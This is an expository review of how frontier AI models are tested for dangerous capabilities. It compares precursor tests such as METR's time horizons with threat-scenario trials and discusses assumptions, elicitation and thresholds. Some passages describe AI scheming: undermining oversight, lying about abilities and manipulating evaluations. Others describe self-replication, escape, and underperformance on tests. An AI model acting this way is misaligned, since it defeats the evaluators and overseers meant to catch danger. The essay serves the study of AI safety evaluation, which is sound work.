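# Testing AI for General Enabling Capabilities or for Specific Threat Scenarios

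## The two kinds of test and what each result is meant to show

Dangerous-capability evaluations test an AI model for abilities that could contribute to harm on a very large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer networks. AI companies run these tests on their most advanced models, usually before release, and government institutes and independent research groups also run some. The results inform decisions about release, safeguards and how closely to guard a model against theft. Because nobody can safely test a catastrophe itself, evaluators use two broad kinds of smaller test. One kind measures general abilities that many harmful plans would depend on. The other has a model, or people working with a model, act out as much of a specific threat as is safe.

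METR, a research organisation that studies how well AI models work without help, tests for general capabilities. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave models 170 tasks and compared their success with the time skilled people needed. One task, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Another, making a program for testing financial trades run about thirty times faster, takes eight hours. The researchers use the results to compute a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR (2026) has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks.

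The sample tasks that Kwa and colleagues print mention no weapon, victim or attack. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its current measurements, describes the suite as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and *Think Fast* (2026) records that the public portion includes a puzzle in SQL injection, which means slipping commands into a website's database queries. These exercises still involve no attacker or plan. The link to catastrophe comes from an argument outside the tasks. Kwa and colleagues point out that sufficiently capable systems could develop weapons autonomously or replicate outside human control, and work of that kind is long and complicated.

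By contrast, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a laboratory trial of uplift, which means how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they already have. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without, which was not a significant difference.

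METR's suite is a precursor test, which measures an ability without acting out any particular harm. An enabling capability is an ability that many harmful plans would need, such as carrying out long tasks unaided. The laboratory trial is a scenario test, which acts out a specific threat, or a large part of one, with a named actor, target and sequence of steps.

### The list of 2023

The two kinds of test have been grouped together from early on. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observed that most evaluation suites at the time covered general capabilities rather than specific risks, and that tests for dangerous capabilities were largely improvised attempts to draw out some undesirable behaviour. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more systematic programme and listed nine capabilities to look for. Some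 are close to a recognisable harm: cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, and persuasion and manipulation. Long-horizon planning (making and adapting plans of many dependent steps in any domain) and AI development (building or improving other AI systems) are enabling capabilities. The entry on self-proliferation reads almost like a short scenario, in which a model escapes its environment, earns money, buys computing power and runs further AI systems on it.

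Shevlane and colleagues left "many generically useful capabilities" off their list, including browsing the internet and understanding text, though they granted that these might matter too. They said they chose the listed abilities because most help in exerting influence or threatening security, and some would help a misaligned system (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) to evade oversight. It is hard to see how long-horizon planning meets these criteria if browsing does not. They also expected the most dangerous situations to combine several capabilities, some of which a user, hired workers or another AI system might supply. Testing each ability separately cannot show which combinations would be enough to create such a situation.

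*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which cites Shevlane and colleagues, still has this mixture. It places cyber and weapons knowledge alongside AI research and "unconstrained autonomy".

### From a threat to a decision

A score is evidence about risk only if several further claims hold. These claims link a threat model to a required capability, then to a proxy task, a score, a threshold and a decision.

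A threat model is an account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what the AI would add. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, describes how to build one for network attacks in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Analysts begin with the worst outcomes, drawing on past attacks such as NotPetya and on expert workshops. They then write scenarios that specify the actor, the weaknesses exploited, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage, and state what tools, skills and resources they assume the attacker has.

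Analysts next identify the capability that the AI would have to contribute by looking for a bottleneck, a step that most would-be attackers cannot now get past. If a group already writes convincing phishing emails but cannot find new software flaws, a model that writes good emails helps it little. The required capability may be quite narrow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that many harmful outcomes do not require broad excellence, and that several moderate abilities may be enough when someone combines them in a suitable workflow.

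Testing that capability directly is often illegal or unsafe, so evaluators use a proxy task, a safe and measurable substitute for the dangerous one. Hong and colleagues had their novices produce adeno-associated virus, which laboratories routinely use to carry genes, instead of a pathogen. In cybersecurity, a common proxy is the capture-the-flag exercise, a puzzle in which the model must break into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a more elaborate proxy, a simulated computer network in which a model can safely attempt a whole attack. The Frontier Model Forum notes that ranges also leave things out, most obviously human defenders.

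The score depends on how hard the evaluators tried to bring out the best a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. This effort is called elicitation, and a low score may only reflect weak elicitation. The score also needs a baseline. Anderljung and colleagues hold that a capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk above what was possible without it. A measurement of uplift includes that comparison. A time horizon compares the model with skilled people, so it does not show how much more the model would help an attacker than a search engine already does.

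Many companies have published a safety framework, a policy that links levels of capability to the safeguards they require. A capability threshold is the level at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. The Forum's cyber report compares capability thresholds with three alternatives. Training compute is easy to count but tracks danger poorly. A threshold based on risk itself, as a likelihood or severity of harm, would be the most direct if anyone could estimate it reliably. An outcome threshold is based on how much the model contributes to a specific threat scenario, which ties the threshold to a real harm but requires defining a realistic scenario. Capability thresholds have become the most common choice in cybersecurity. Their wording leaves much to judgement, since several depend on whether the model's help is "significant" or "meaningful", and the industry has not agreed what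 those words mean.

The last step is deciding whether to release the model, restrict it, add safeguards or test further. According to the Forum, a single evaluation will rarely be enough to show that a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and it remains unclear which combination of evidence would be.

Precursor tests join this chain at the second link. METR's suite starts from a capability, and its tasks aren't dictated by any particular threat model. The score therefore doesn't show what level would be dangerous, and somebody has to argue separately that a time horizon of so many hours matters for a given threat. Scenario tests start at the first link and build the threat's actor and steps into the proxy task, so the score already has a meaning within the threat, such as how many novices finished or how much of the network the model took over. The proxy task still differs from the real threat.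 *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states the general condition that results matter to the extent that the tested abilities transfer to the environments, tools and permissions of the pathway in question.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) shows how test scores support only limited conclusions without a detailed account of who would do what with the models. The lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested belonged in the yellow zone, the middle band of its three-level scale, for biological and chemical risk. It added that any further claim would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment.

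### Two meanings of "precursor"

Evaluators may call an ability a precursor because many harmful plans rely on it, which is a claim about coverage, or because it appears before the dangerous ability, which is a claim about timing. The term "enabling capability" fits the first meaning. Strictly, a precursor capability is one that evaluators expect to appear before a dangerous one and test for as an early warning. Since a precursor test may rely on either claim or both, it helps to know which claims a given test relies on.

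The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a general guide to how companies test their models, discusses both coverage and timing. For coverage, it recommends benchmarks of foundational abilities, such as mathematical reasoning and scientific understanding, because these correlate strongly with performance in specialised fields and might spare developers from testing every dangerous field exhaustively. For timing, it describes "leading indicators", light tests that developers run during training to catch a jump in ability early. The guide allows the same types of benchmark to serve both purposes.

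An ability that many plans depend on may not give early warning of each one. For example, a model might talk a novice through a difficult laboratory step well before it could run a week-long project unaided, so testing its ability to do long tasks would give no warning of that help. An early warning may also apply to only one kind of threat. Partial success at finding software flaws may regularly come before full success, yet be little evidence of what the model can do in biology.

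They also need different evidence. To support coverage, an evaluator must show that models with higher general scores also do better in the dangerous fields, or at least that those fields require the ability. To support timing, an evaluator needs a record of which ability came first, by how much, and how often the warning proved false. Shevlane and colleagues proposed studying weaker models for early signs before training a stronger one, but conceded that some capabilities emerge only at larger scale, with no sign of them in smaller models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) sets a stricter standard, based on experiments well below the scale of commercial training. It requires forecasters to state the lead time in advance and to count false alarms on training runs arranged so that the ability never appears. In the paper's own case, a signal at step 1,000 of training would predict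 that the ability arrives between steps 1,110 and 1,360. No forecast this precise exists for the large models that companies release. In its guide, the Forum acknowledges that developers cannot yet reliably predict how a gain on a given benchmark will translate into real-world capability.

### Three assessments and the order between them

The Forum's guide sorts company practices into three types of assessment. It reflects what the companies being tested consider workable, so it is better evidence of what they do than of whether their practices are adequate.

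A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model its developer has already judged safe to release, the developer infers that the new one is acceptable too. The same reasoning applies if the new model scores about the same as one made safe by certain safeguards and will have those safeguards as well. The evaluations are mostly precursor tests, such as general science questions and software problems, but some question sets are closer to weapons knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum lists several weaknesses. Benchmarks often connect only indirectly to real risks and leave out external obstacles such as restricted materials; few people check whether they measure what they are meant to; top models reach near-perfect scores, so the test no longer distinguishes between them; and companies run them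 differently. Extrapolation also becomes less reliable as a model nears a threshold, where a small gain may matter a lot. And because the new model is judged relative to the older one, any mistake in judging the older model carries over.

A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific ability that experts believe would remove a barrier to severe harm. Examples in the guide include virology troubleshooting questions, with the model's performance compared to that of medical professionals, and tests of whether a model can evade detection in a cyberattack. If an attack requires an ability that the attacker lacks, a model's failure on that one test is enough for reassurance. Passing removes only one of the barriers, so if a model passes the tests for every bottleneck the developer can identify, the developer adds safeguards or tests further.

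The conclusion then depends on having named the right bottleneck. The guide's example is thinking up new biological threats. A model may fail at that task and still help an attacker in some way that nobody evaluated. A model that fails with today's tools may also pass with next year's, or two models may each supply what the other lacks.

In a threat simulation assessment, people or models attempt a substantial part of a scenario from end to end. In the guide's biological example, novices attempt a core sequence of steps with and without a model, which closely matches the trial that Hong and colleagues later ran. Such a test needs no assumption about which step is the bottleneck, and the Forum considers it the most direct measure of risk widely available. It still relies on proxies, and the experimenters supply the goal, the laboratory and the materials, which removes obstacles that a real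 attacker would face. Negative results call for particular caution. In the laboratory trial, so few people in either group finished the core sequence that the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* goes further and says that established evaluation methods cannot provide high-confidence assurance about a model's worst-case risks.

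The guide suggests starting with the least expensive tests. Relative assessments take days and often suffice for models behind the frontier. If the comparison is inconclusive, a bottleneck assessment follows, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Threat simulation comes last, for models with no identifiable bottleneck left. It is so expensive that the guide suggests running some studies periodically, for AI models in general, instead of for each release. The Forum presents this order as a conceptual sequence and expects companies to run tests in parallel or go back and forth between them. For instance, a trial with people can check whether a supposed bottleneck is real.

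Models that developers expect to stay well below the frontier on broad indicators typically skip the later assessments. If developers follow this sequence strictly, a model with ordinary general scores but unusual ability at one dangerous task might never be given the test that would reveal it. The guide partly accounts for this by advising experts to watch for narrow improvements that general benchmarks miss, and developers to err on the side of testing too many models.

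Bottleneck assessments sit between precursor and scenario tests. They start from a threat model, as scenario tests do, but examine an ability separately from the attack it would serve, as precursor tests do. The Forum concedes that the line between them and threat simulations is not always precise. The bottleneck tasks in its later cyber report range from gathering public information about a target to planning and executing an entire attack on a well-defended one, which is effectively a threat simulation. The distinction from precursor tests is just as loose. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems from METR, supplies seven of the tasks in the original time-horizon suite, and the Forum's guide cites it as an example of a bottleneck evaluation for autonomous research. The problems are the same in both uses, but for a bottleneck assessment experts must first argue that the ability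 to solve them is what a particular threat still lacks.

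## The argument from theory: covering unlisted plans against reading the result

Evaluators can test for the ability still missing from a threat scenario only if someone has thought of that scenario. Precursor tests appeal to people who doubt that anyone can think of every threat, while scenario tests appeal to those who doubt that a developer can judge how dangerous a model is from a score for general ability. Both doubts are reasonable, and each supports an argument whose premises one can examine separately.

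### The case for each kind of test

The argument for precursor tests is that nobody can list every way an AI model might contribute to a catastrophe, but many of the possible plans require the same few enabling capabilities. An evaluator who shows that a model lacks one of these capabilities has therefore ruled out every plan that requires it, including plans nobody has described.

Few people dispute that the list of plans is incomplete. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that models learn from such different material, and in such different ways, that people will struggle to foresee all their abilities. They suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that human experts miss.

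By definition, a model also cannot carry out a plan if it lacks an ability the plan needs, so the argument depends on how many plans need the shared ability. A plan that takes weeks of work may not need a model that can work unaided for long, because a person can do most of the work and ask the model only about the few steps they cannot manage. The premise that plans need the shared ability is more plausible when the model acts alone. Even then, as with a bottleneck assessment, only a negative result rules anything out.

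The argument for scenario tests starts from a developer's need to decide whether a model is too capable to release without further safeguards. How much capability is too much depends on who would use the model, for what purpose, and what else they would need, and only a concrete threat supplies those details.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes a version of this argument. The paper, by Carter Musheno, an intern there, recommends measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm. Musheno compares the actor's money, expertise, equipment and contacts to a ladder up to a gate, with the harm on the other side. AI can add rungs, but actors start at different heights. A model that explains uranium enrichment brings an ordinary person little closer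 to a nuclear weapon, because it doesn't supply centrifuges or fissile material. Technical knowledge may be part of what a state with nuclear scientists and civilian reactors still lacks.

The same reasoning applies to impressive research results. In one study the article describes, researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design thousands of candidate viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. Musheno doubts that this puts a weapon within a malicious novice's reach, because the work took experts, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A well-equipped laboratory might gain more from it.

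CSIS wants evaluators to record the harmful outcome, what the actor already has, and which bottleneck the model eases. They would also record the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, the obstacles that remain, and any benefit to defenders. A time horizon provides almost none of this information, because it is the same number no matter who uses the model.

Other industries answer "how much is too much?" more directly, by setting numerical limits on risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. AI companies' capability thresholds, by contrast, capture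 the possibility of harm but often leave out the attackers and circumstances that determine how likely it is.

It is also difficult to measure how close an actor is to being able to cause harm. Evaluators can recruit novices for a trial but not a hostile state, and Barnett and Thiergart note that information about what the most capable states can do is classified. CSIS proposes that US defence, energy and health departments help design the tests, which might ease that problem. CSIS also concedes that testing before release cannot model every scenario, which is the starting premise of the argument for precursor tests.

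### Working backwards from a harm

An organisation can start from threats and still end up with a fairly general test. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, explained how to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). METR's researchers begin with a threat model and ask what the AI would have to do in it. For self-replication, the AI might have to find criminal groups willing to rent servers to it while a government tries to prevent this.

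The researchers then turn each activity into a task they can run legally and repeatedly. The most realistic version might take weeks and cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in computing. From there they work towards shorter, cheaper and more numerous tasks, and ideally a simple test of the hardest steps, such as whether the model can recognise the correct next move. Each conversion loses some realism, and Barnes wants to understand how each one might fail.

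Testing only the key missing ability would be quicker, but Barnes thinks that ability is hard to identify because people are poor judges of what is holding a model back. They have often assumed that a task required general intelligence, only for a model to do it in some unexpected way. Medical and legal exams are a reasonable guide to how well a person will practise, but a much worse guide for a model. Questions that are quick to write or collect from the internet also tend to be those that models master before the real task.

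This account makes the contrast between the two kinds of test less clear-cut. A short software task may be derived from a threat model, but readers cannot tell from its score which threat that was or how much realism was lost in the conversions.

Barnes was also wary of treating every ability that METR tests for as a threat. METR was then focusing on whether models could greatly accelerate AI research. She told Filan that calling this a threat model was a "type error", though some of her colleagues disagreed. In her view, faster AI research matters because other dangers could then arrive very quickly. Testing for this ability therefore helps to set the buffer, the margin between the point where developers act and the point where a model becomes dangerous.

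She described two ways to set a buffer. Evaluators can define the dangerous level first and work down from it, or they can build the hardest test they are confident a model will pass before it becomes dangerous, and make the test harder as their understanding improves. Both methods still need a threat model to relate the test to a danger.

### A worked example with invented numbers

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous. There are ten possible harmful plans, and each dangerous model can carry out two of them, chosen at random. The other 90 models can carry out none.

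Evaluators have thought of four of the ten plans and test every model on those four, without error. The tests miss a dangerous model when both its plans are among the six untested ones. This is true of 15 of the 45 possible pairs, so the tests miss a dangerous model one time in three. Any model they catch is certainly dangerous, and the evaluators know at least one plan it can carry out.

That one-in-three figure assumes there are ten plans. If there were 20, the same four tests would miss 120 of 190 pairs, or 63%. Evaluators who do not know how many plans they have overlooked cannot tell which figure applies.

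Now suppose that all ten plans need the same enabling capability and that a precursor test detects it perfectly. The test flags all 10 dangerous models, along with 40 harmless ones that have the capability but cannot complete any plan. The 50 unflagged models are safe. A flagged model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the flag does not show which plan to worry about. That chance depends on how common dangerous models are. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, and the test flagged the same share of harmless ones, it would be about 2%.

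The evaluators can then run their four scenario tests on the 50 flagged models. On average, about 3.3 dangerous models will pass, alongside the 40 harmless ones, so a flagged model that passes all four tests has a 7.7% chance of being dangerous. If the evaluators had run only the scenario tests, they would have put the chance at 3.6% for every model that passed. The precursor test shows that the dangerous models that pass are all among about 43 models instead of 93, though it doesn't identify any additional dangerous models.

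The precursor test's perfect record depends on every plan needing the ability. If only five of the ten plans need it, a dangerous model whose two plans are both among the other five might lack the ability, and the test would not flag it. Ten of the 45 possible pairs of plans fall entirely within those other five, so the test can miss up to 22% of dangerous models.

Choosing scenarios sensibly can close this gap. If all four scenario tests cover plans that do not need the ability, only one such plan remains untested. Every dangerous model that the precursor test misses can then carry out at least one tested plan, and the evaluators catch it. They would catch none of these models if all four scenarios needed the ability. A developer that already tests for long unaided work may therefore gain more from testing a threat that does not require it, such as brief help with a difficult laboratory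 step, than from testing another long autonomous attack.

### What evaluators have to assume

Real tests make errors, and real evaluators cannot look up which plans need which abilities. For a model that already exists, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions that must hold before a developer can infer safety from a test result: that evaluators have considered all the relevant threats, that the proxy tasks are a good measure of the dangerous tasks, and that elicitation has brought out what the model can do.

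They give seven assumptions for forecasting future models from precursors. Three are versions of the assumptions for existing models. The other four are that the dangerous ability cannot arise without the precursor, that the gap between them is wide enough for evaluators to catch the precursor in time, that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate.

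These lists separate existing models from future ones, not scenario tests from precursor tests, which developers may use for coverage or for early warning. Sorted by use, the main assumptions fall out like this:

| Assumption | Scenario test | Precursor test used to rule out plans | Precursor test used as early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators know the relevant threats | Needed | Needed in part | Needed in part |
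| The proxy task reflects the real ability | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Elicitation brings out the ability | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| The danger requires the precursor | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| The precursor appears early enough | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Forecasts of later models are accurate | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

Precursor tests require knowledge of the threats "in part" because they only partly solve the problem of unlisted plans. An evaluator does not have to describe an unlisted plan but must still assume that it requires the enabling capability, and nobody can check that assumption for a plan that nobody has described. Barnett and Thiergart accept that the order in which some abilities appear is predictable. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they know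 of no good method for establishing that one ability must come before another, and they conclude that developers cannot currently justify assuming such an order rigorously.

In their other paper, Barnett and Thiergart illustrate two further ways early warning can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be narrower than expected, so that a model acquires both between two scheduled evaluations. Or there may be no warning period at all, for instance because a third factor produces both abilities at once. A developer could also cross the gap without a larger training run, by using better algorithms or adding new tools to a finished model.

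Neither failure undermines a scenario test of an existing model, because the test doesn't depend on a precursor. But a scenario test gives no advance notice either. If the worry is misuse by outsiders, the developer can still withhold the model, provided nobody steals it. If the worry is a model that acts against its developers, testing after training may come too late, because the harm could occur during training or internal use. Barnes was less troubled by late warnings. She told Filan that detecting a dangerous ability soon after it appears would be valuable, even with little notice, since the worst consequences need not follow instantly.

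Elicitation is a problem for every kind of test, because success proves that a model has an ability but failure does not prove that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart cite CyberSecEval 2, a set of computer-security exercises in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. When Google's Project Naptime gave the same model different tools and a different way of working, the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them over several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with some of the skills for a dangerous task might pick up the rest from material it reads while working.

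Some evidence suggests that such surprises are not the rule. When METR tested GPT-4 before its release, the researchers forecast how quickly the public would draw out abilities the tests had missed. Barnes told Filan that the outcome was at the low end of what they expected. The researchers had also tried to allow for improvements that seemed likely to come soon. Because GPT-4 was bad at using websites, a person operated the browser on its instructions. When it made a mistake that further training would probably fix, they corrected it and let it continue. The model still failed at later steps, which made it look further from dangerous than one unexplained failure would have. This technique is useful, but it gives a soft upper limit, not a proof. One model from 2023 is also weak evidence about its successors, and Barnes herself said that METR lacked good evidence of upper bounds.

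Weak elicitation particularly undermines the coverage argument, which relies entirely on negative results. In the invented example, suppose every test independently overlooks an ability one time in five. The precursor test then misses 20% of dangerous models instead of none, and the four scenario tests together miss 45% instead of 33%. The scenario tests still miss more, but their miss rate rises less, and any success they record remains valid.

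Scenario tests are harder to run well in another respect. Companies train their models for ordinary work such as debugging code, and Barnes expects a model to do more or less its best on such tasks. Given a long task that looks criminal, the model may refuse or perform worse than it could, and evaluators may then mistake a refusal for an inability. They can reduce the problem by testing a version of the model without safety training.

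The assumption about proxies is also a weakness of both kinds of test. Failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if success at that task is necessary for success at the real one. If an attacker finds another route, the result is worthless. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the proxy for misuse by people, if evaluators understand the threats as well as attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for a model acting alone, which might succeed by means no human would use. This is a problem for the coverage argument, because plans in which the model acts alone are the most likely to need an enabling capability such as long unaided work, but proxy tasks are least trustworthy for those plans.

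They think regulators should require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, have independent experts review the justifications, and halt development where these are inadequate. They also believe that nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions, so the rule would stop a great deal of development. The lists can be useful even to readers who reject the rule, because they show what to ask about each result. For a precursor test, the main question is whether the danger really requires the precursor, and for a scenario test it is whether the evaluators chose the right scenarios.

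### Joining general abilities to concrete threats

If each kind of test lacks what the other supplies, an obvious response is to connect them, and Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose doing so with causal chains. They define a precursory capability as a "but for" skill, a simpler skill without which some further action is impossible. To empty a vault, for example, a thief must be able to pick locks. That takes skill with tools, which in turn takes good hand-eye coordination and the ability to hold a tool. Pistillo and Stix would draw a similar chain for each dangerous ability, leading up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Developers would tell a government AI safety institute about each precursor as soon as they found it, before releasing the model.

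Pistillo and Stix illustrate the chain with scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They do not present the example as a finished analysis. At the start of the chain, the model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Next, it can reason that others have power over it and that its goals differ from theirs. Later, it can reason that it needs to undermine their oversight, and then it can act covertly and lie about its abilities. At the end, it can manipulate evaluations without anyone noticing.

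A chain of this kind shows where a precursor result falls on the path to a harm, which a score alone does not. Pistillo and Stix contrast such chains with the capability thresholds in developers' policies at the time, which marked levels of ability without necessarily showing that one led to another. Chains might also help with coverage. Pistillo and Stix would like future versions to link the skills in a network, and a skill that appears in many chains would be an enabling capability. Counting those chains would let other people check the claim that many plans share an ability.

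Drawing a chain does not show that its steps are necessary. A thief with explosives doesn't need to pick locks, and a model may have a similar shortcut. Each chain also ends at a red line that somebody had to name, so the method misses dangers that nobody has considered.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem by trying to lengthen the list. It divides catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on past events are prone to what the paper calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened.

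They start from a US terrorism-insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from fictional attacks. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The instructions give the time, the amount of explosive, and the wind speed and direction, so insurers can work out which customers would suffer losses.

For AI, one team would write an equally specific account of a catastrophe, including its actors, the order of events and the points where a different action would have prevented it. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. The organisers would combine these figures with estimates for events that have already happened, publish the result and commission the next story. The paper stresses that the two groups should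 be independent.

In the paper's mathematical model, the gain from systematic speculation is the underestimate it avoids. An event with a yearly rate λ and an average loss ξ adds λξ to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who does not speculate systematically thinks of the event with probability π, and so underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π)λξ on average. In an invented example, an event that would occur once in 50 years and cost $10 billion adds $200 million a year. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of thinking of it would underestimate the yearly loss by $150 million on average. If such analysts get better over time at noticing new risks, the advantage of systematic speculation is largest in the early rounds.

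Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the underwriters have no real catastrophe to check their estimates against. The model accounts for this by making the estimates less precise, but it assumes that the errors average out to zero. That assumption is generous for events nobody has seen, since a group of experts could easily all err in the same direction. Carpenter and colleagues also warn of overconfidence. People who have spent a long time imagining disasters may come to believe they have missed few, and the procedure cannot count the ones they missed.

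Putting a price on a story also provides no evidence about what a model can do. It could help testing by supplying more scenarios and some basis for choosing between them. In the invented example, testing six plans instead of four cuts the share of dangerous models missed from 33% to 13%. New stories could also help check the premise behind precursor tests. If writers who were not thinking about long unaided tasks kept producing plausible catastrophes that required them, this would support the claim that unlisted plans need that ability too. Each plausible catastrophe that did not require them would count against it. The check would be imperfect because writers can overlook the same kinds of catastrophe.

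Evaluators can also use general scores to estimate how AI affects individual steps of a scenario. Ziosi and colleagues describe a 2025 framework by Murray and colleagues that breaks representative scenarios into sequences of events and establishes how each would go without AI. It then uses benchmarks and other indicators to estimate AI's effect on the steps, and combines the estimates into an overall level of risk. Researchers have applied it to nine cybersecurity risk models. The method makes a general score useful for judging a particular threat only if the benchmark tracks performance at the real step, so it also relies on the proxy assumption.

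### Where experts still disagree

Ziosi and colleagues sort the unresolved problems of AI risk management by cause. Some persist because there is no scientific or technical consensus, some because AI practice conflicts with traditional risk management, and others because organisations do not carry out what experts already agree on.

The category of missing consensus includes how to keep capability tests valid and reproducible as models improve quickly. Small differences in prompting or set-up can change a score considerably, which makes comparisons between models and over time unreliable. The category also includes how to infer real-world effects from capability tests, especially where several AI systems interact. Most tests examine one model in isolation, while real work often has vague goals and results that are hard to measure. Both problems affect precursor and scenario tests, though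 a scenario test at least tries to reproduce some of the conditions in which the harm would occur.

Experts also have not agreed on how to make risk models comprehensive and capture how the parts of a threat affect one another. This is a particular problem for scenario testing, because evaluators need such a model to argue that their few scenarios represent the wider danger. The review mentions asking experts for estimates where historical data are missing, but says the proper use and limits of this method for advanced AI remain underexplored.

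The review classes the search for unprecedented events differently, as a conflict with traditional risk management. Established methods draw on records of similar systems, and advanced AI has a short record. Existing databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most probable or severe ones.

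## Direct tests of long tasks, replication and AI research

In 2024, METR released an early draft of a test of autonomous abilities that others could run, with tasks, software and instructions. Few people had published such a test at the time. METR said the tasks measured something like the ability to do professional-level engineering and research unaided in a variety of fields.

The accompanying protocol explains why that ability matters. METR was concerned about AI systems that can do substantial harmful work from start to finish without people being the bottleneck. Such a system would not need harmful goals of its own, since a criminal could steal it and tell it what to do. The system could also hire or manipulate people to help.

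### METR's protocol of 2024

METR sorted its tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person with the relevant expertise. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and the times in each further level are four times as long. Evaluators run the model on each task, several times if necessary, and average the results to get a success rate. They then average the success rates within each level and add up the seven averages. The sum is the model's overall level, L, which they convert into a horizon in hours:

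H = 4^L / 60

The table shows two of METR's invented examples, with a typical task for each level.

| Level | Human time | Typical task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Very quick coding or research question | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | Small debugging problem | 0.94 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | Fixing a Linux server | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | Making a phishing site with a login page and email | 0.5 | 0.5 |
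| 4 | 4–16 hours | Replicating a machine-learning paper | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | Finding duplicate transactions in payment data | 0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | Writing a worm that turns a network into a botnet | 0 | 0.2 |
| **L** | | | **3.3** | **3.7** |
| **H** | | | **1.7 hours** | **2.8 hours** |

Model A's success rates add up to 3.34, so its horizon is 4 to the power of 3.34, or about 103 minutes (1.7 hours). A simpler case shows why the formula works. A model that completes everything in levels 0, 1 and 2 and nothing harder has an L of 3 and a horizon of 64 minutes, which is almost exactly where level 3 begins. Real models fail some easy tasks and pass some hard ones, and these cancel out in the sum. Gaining a whole level multiplies the horizon by four, and gaining half a level doubles it.

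Model B has the longer horizon although it is worse at short tasks. METR would assume from this pattern that the score is misleading. Scores at the top of the scale also depend heavily on individual tasks, because levels 5 and 6 contained only one or two each. If a level has two tasks, solving one adds half a level, which doubles the horizon.

METR wanted developers to tie precautions to this score. They would first raise it to allow for improvements that further training or better elicitation might bring, then compare it with thresholds for keeping the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), using the model internally, releasing it or building a larger successor. METR said it could not yet defend a full set of thresholds. As a starting point, it believed that if the horizon is below one hour, none of these actions is likely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic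 harm, even if the developer later scales the model up fourfold.

METR called this bound very conservative, based on its judgement of what autonomous harm requires. It did not calculate the 0.1% from data. Most of the tasks are routine things a model would need to do reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. A model that succeeds at each of 30 such steps 90% of the time, with no chance to recover from a mistake, completes all 30 only about 4% of the time. At 10% per step, it would almost never finish. For the same reason, METR scored average success rather than whether the model ever succeeds. It noted that a task like building a bioweapon would need different scoring, because one success in many attempts may be enough.

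The claim also depends on the first dangerous autonomous models being fairly general. METR thought this likely, at least for work on a computer, but acknowledged that a model could be very dangerous without scoring well, for example if it were extraordinarily persuasive but clumsy with computers. METR also excluded models that make a pandemic easier to engineer by advising people, so the bound covers only plans that a model would carry out itself.

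### Fitting a curve to task length

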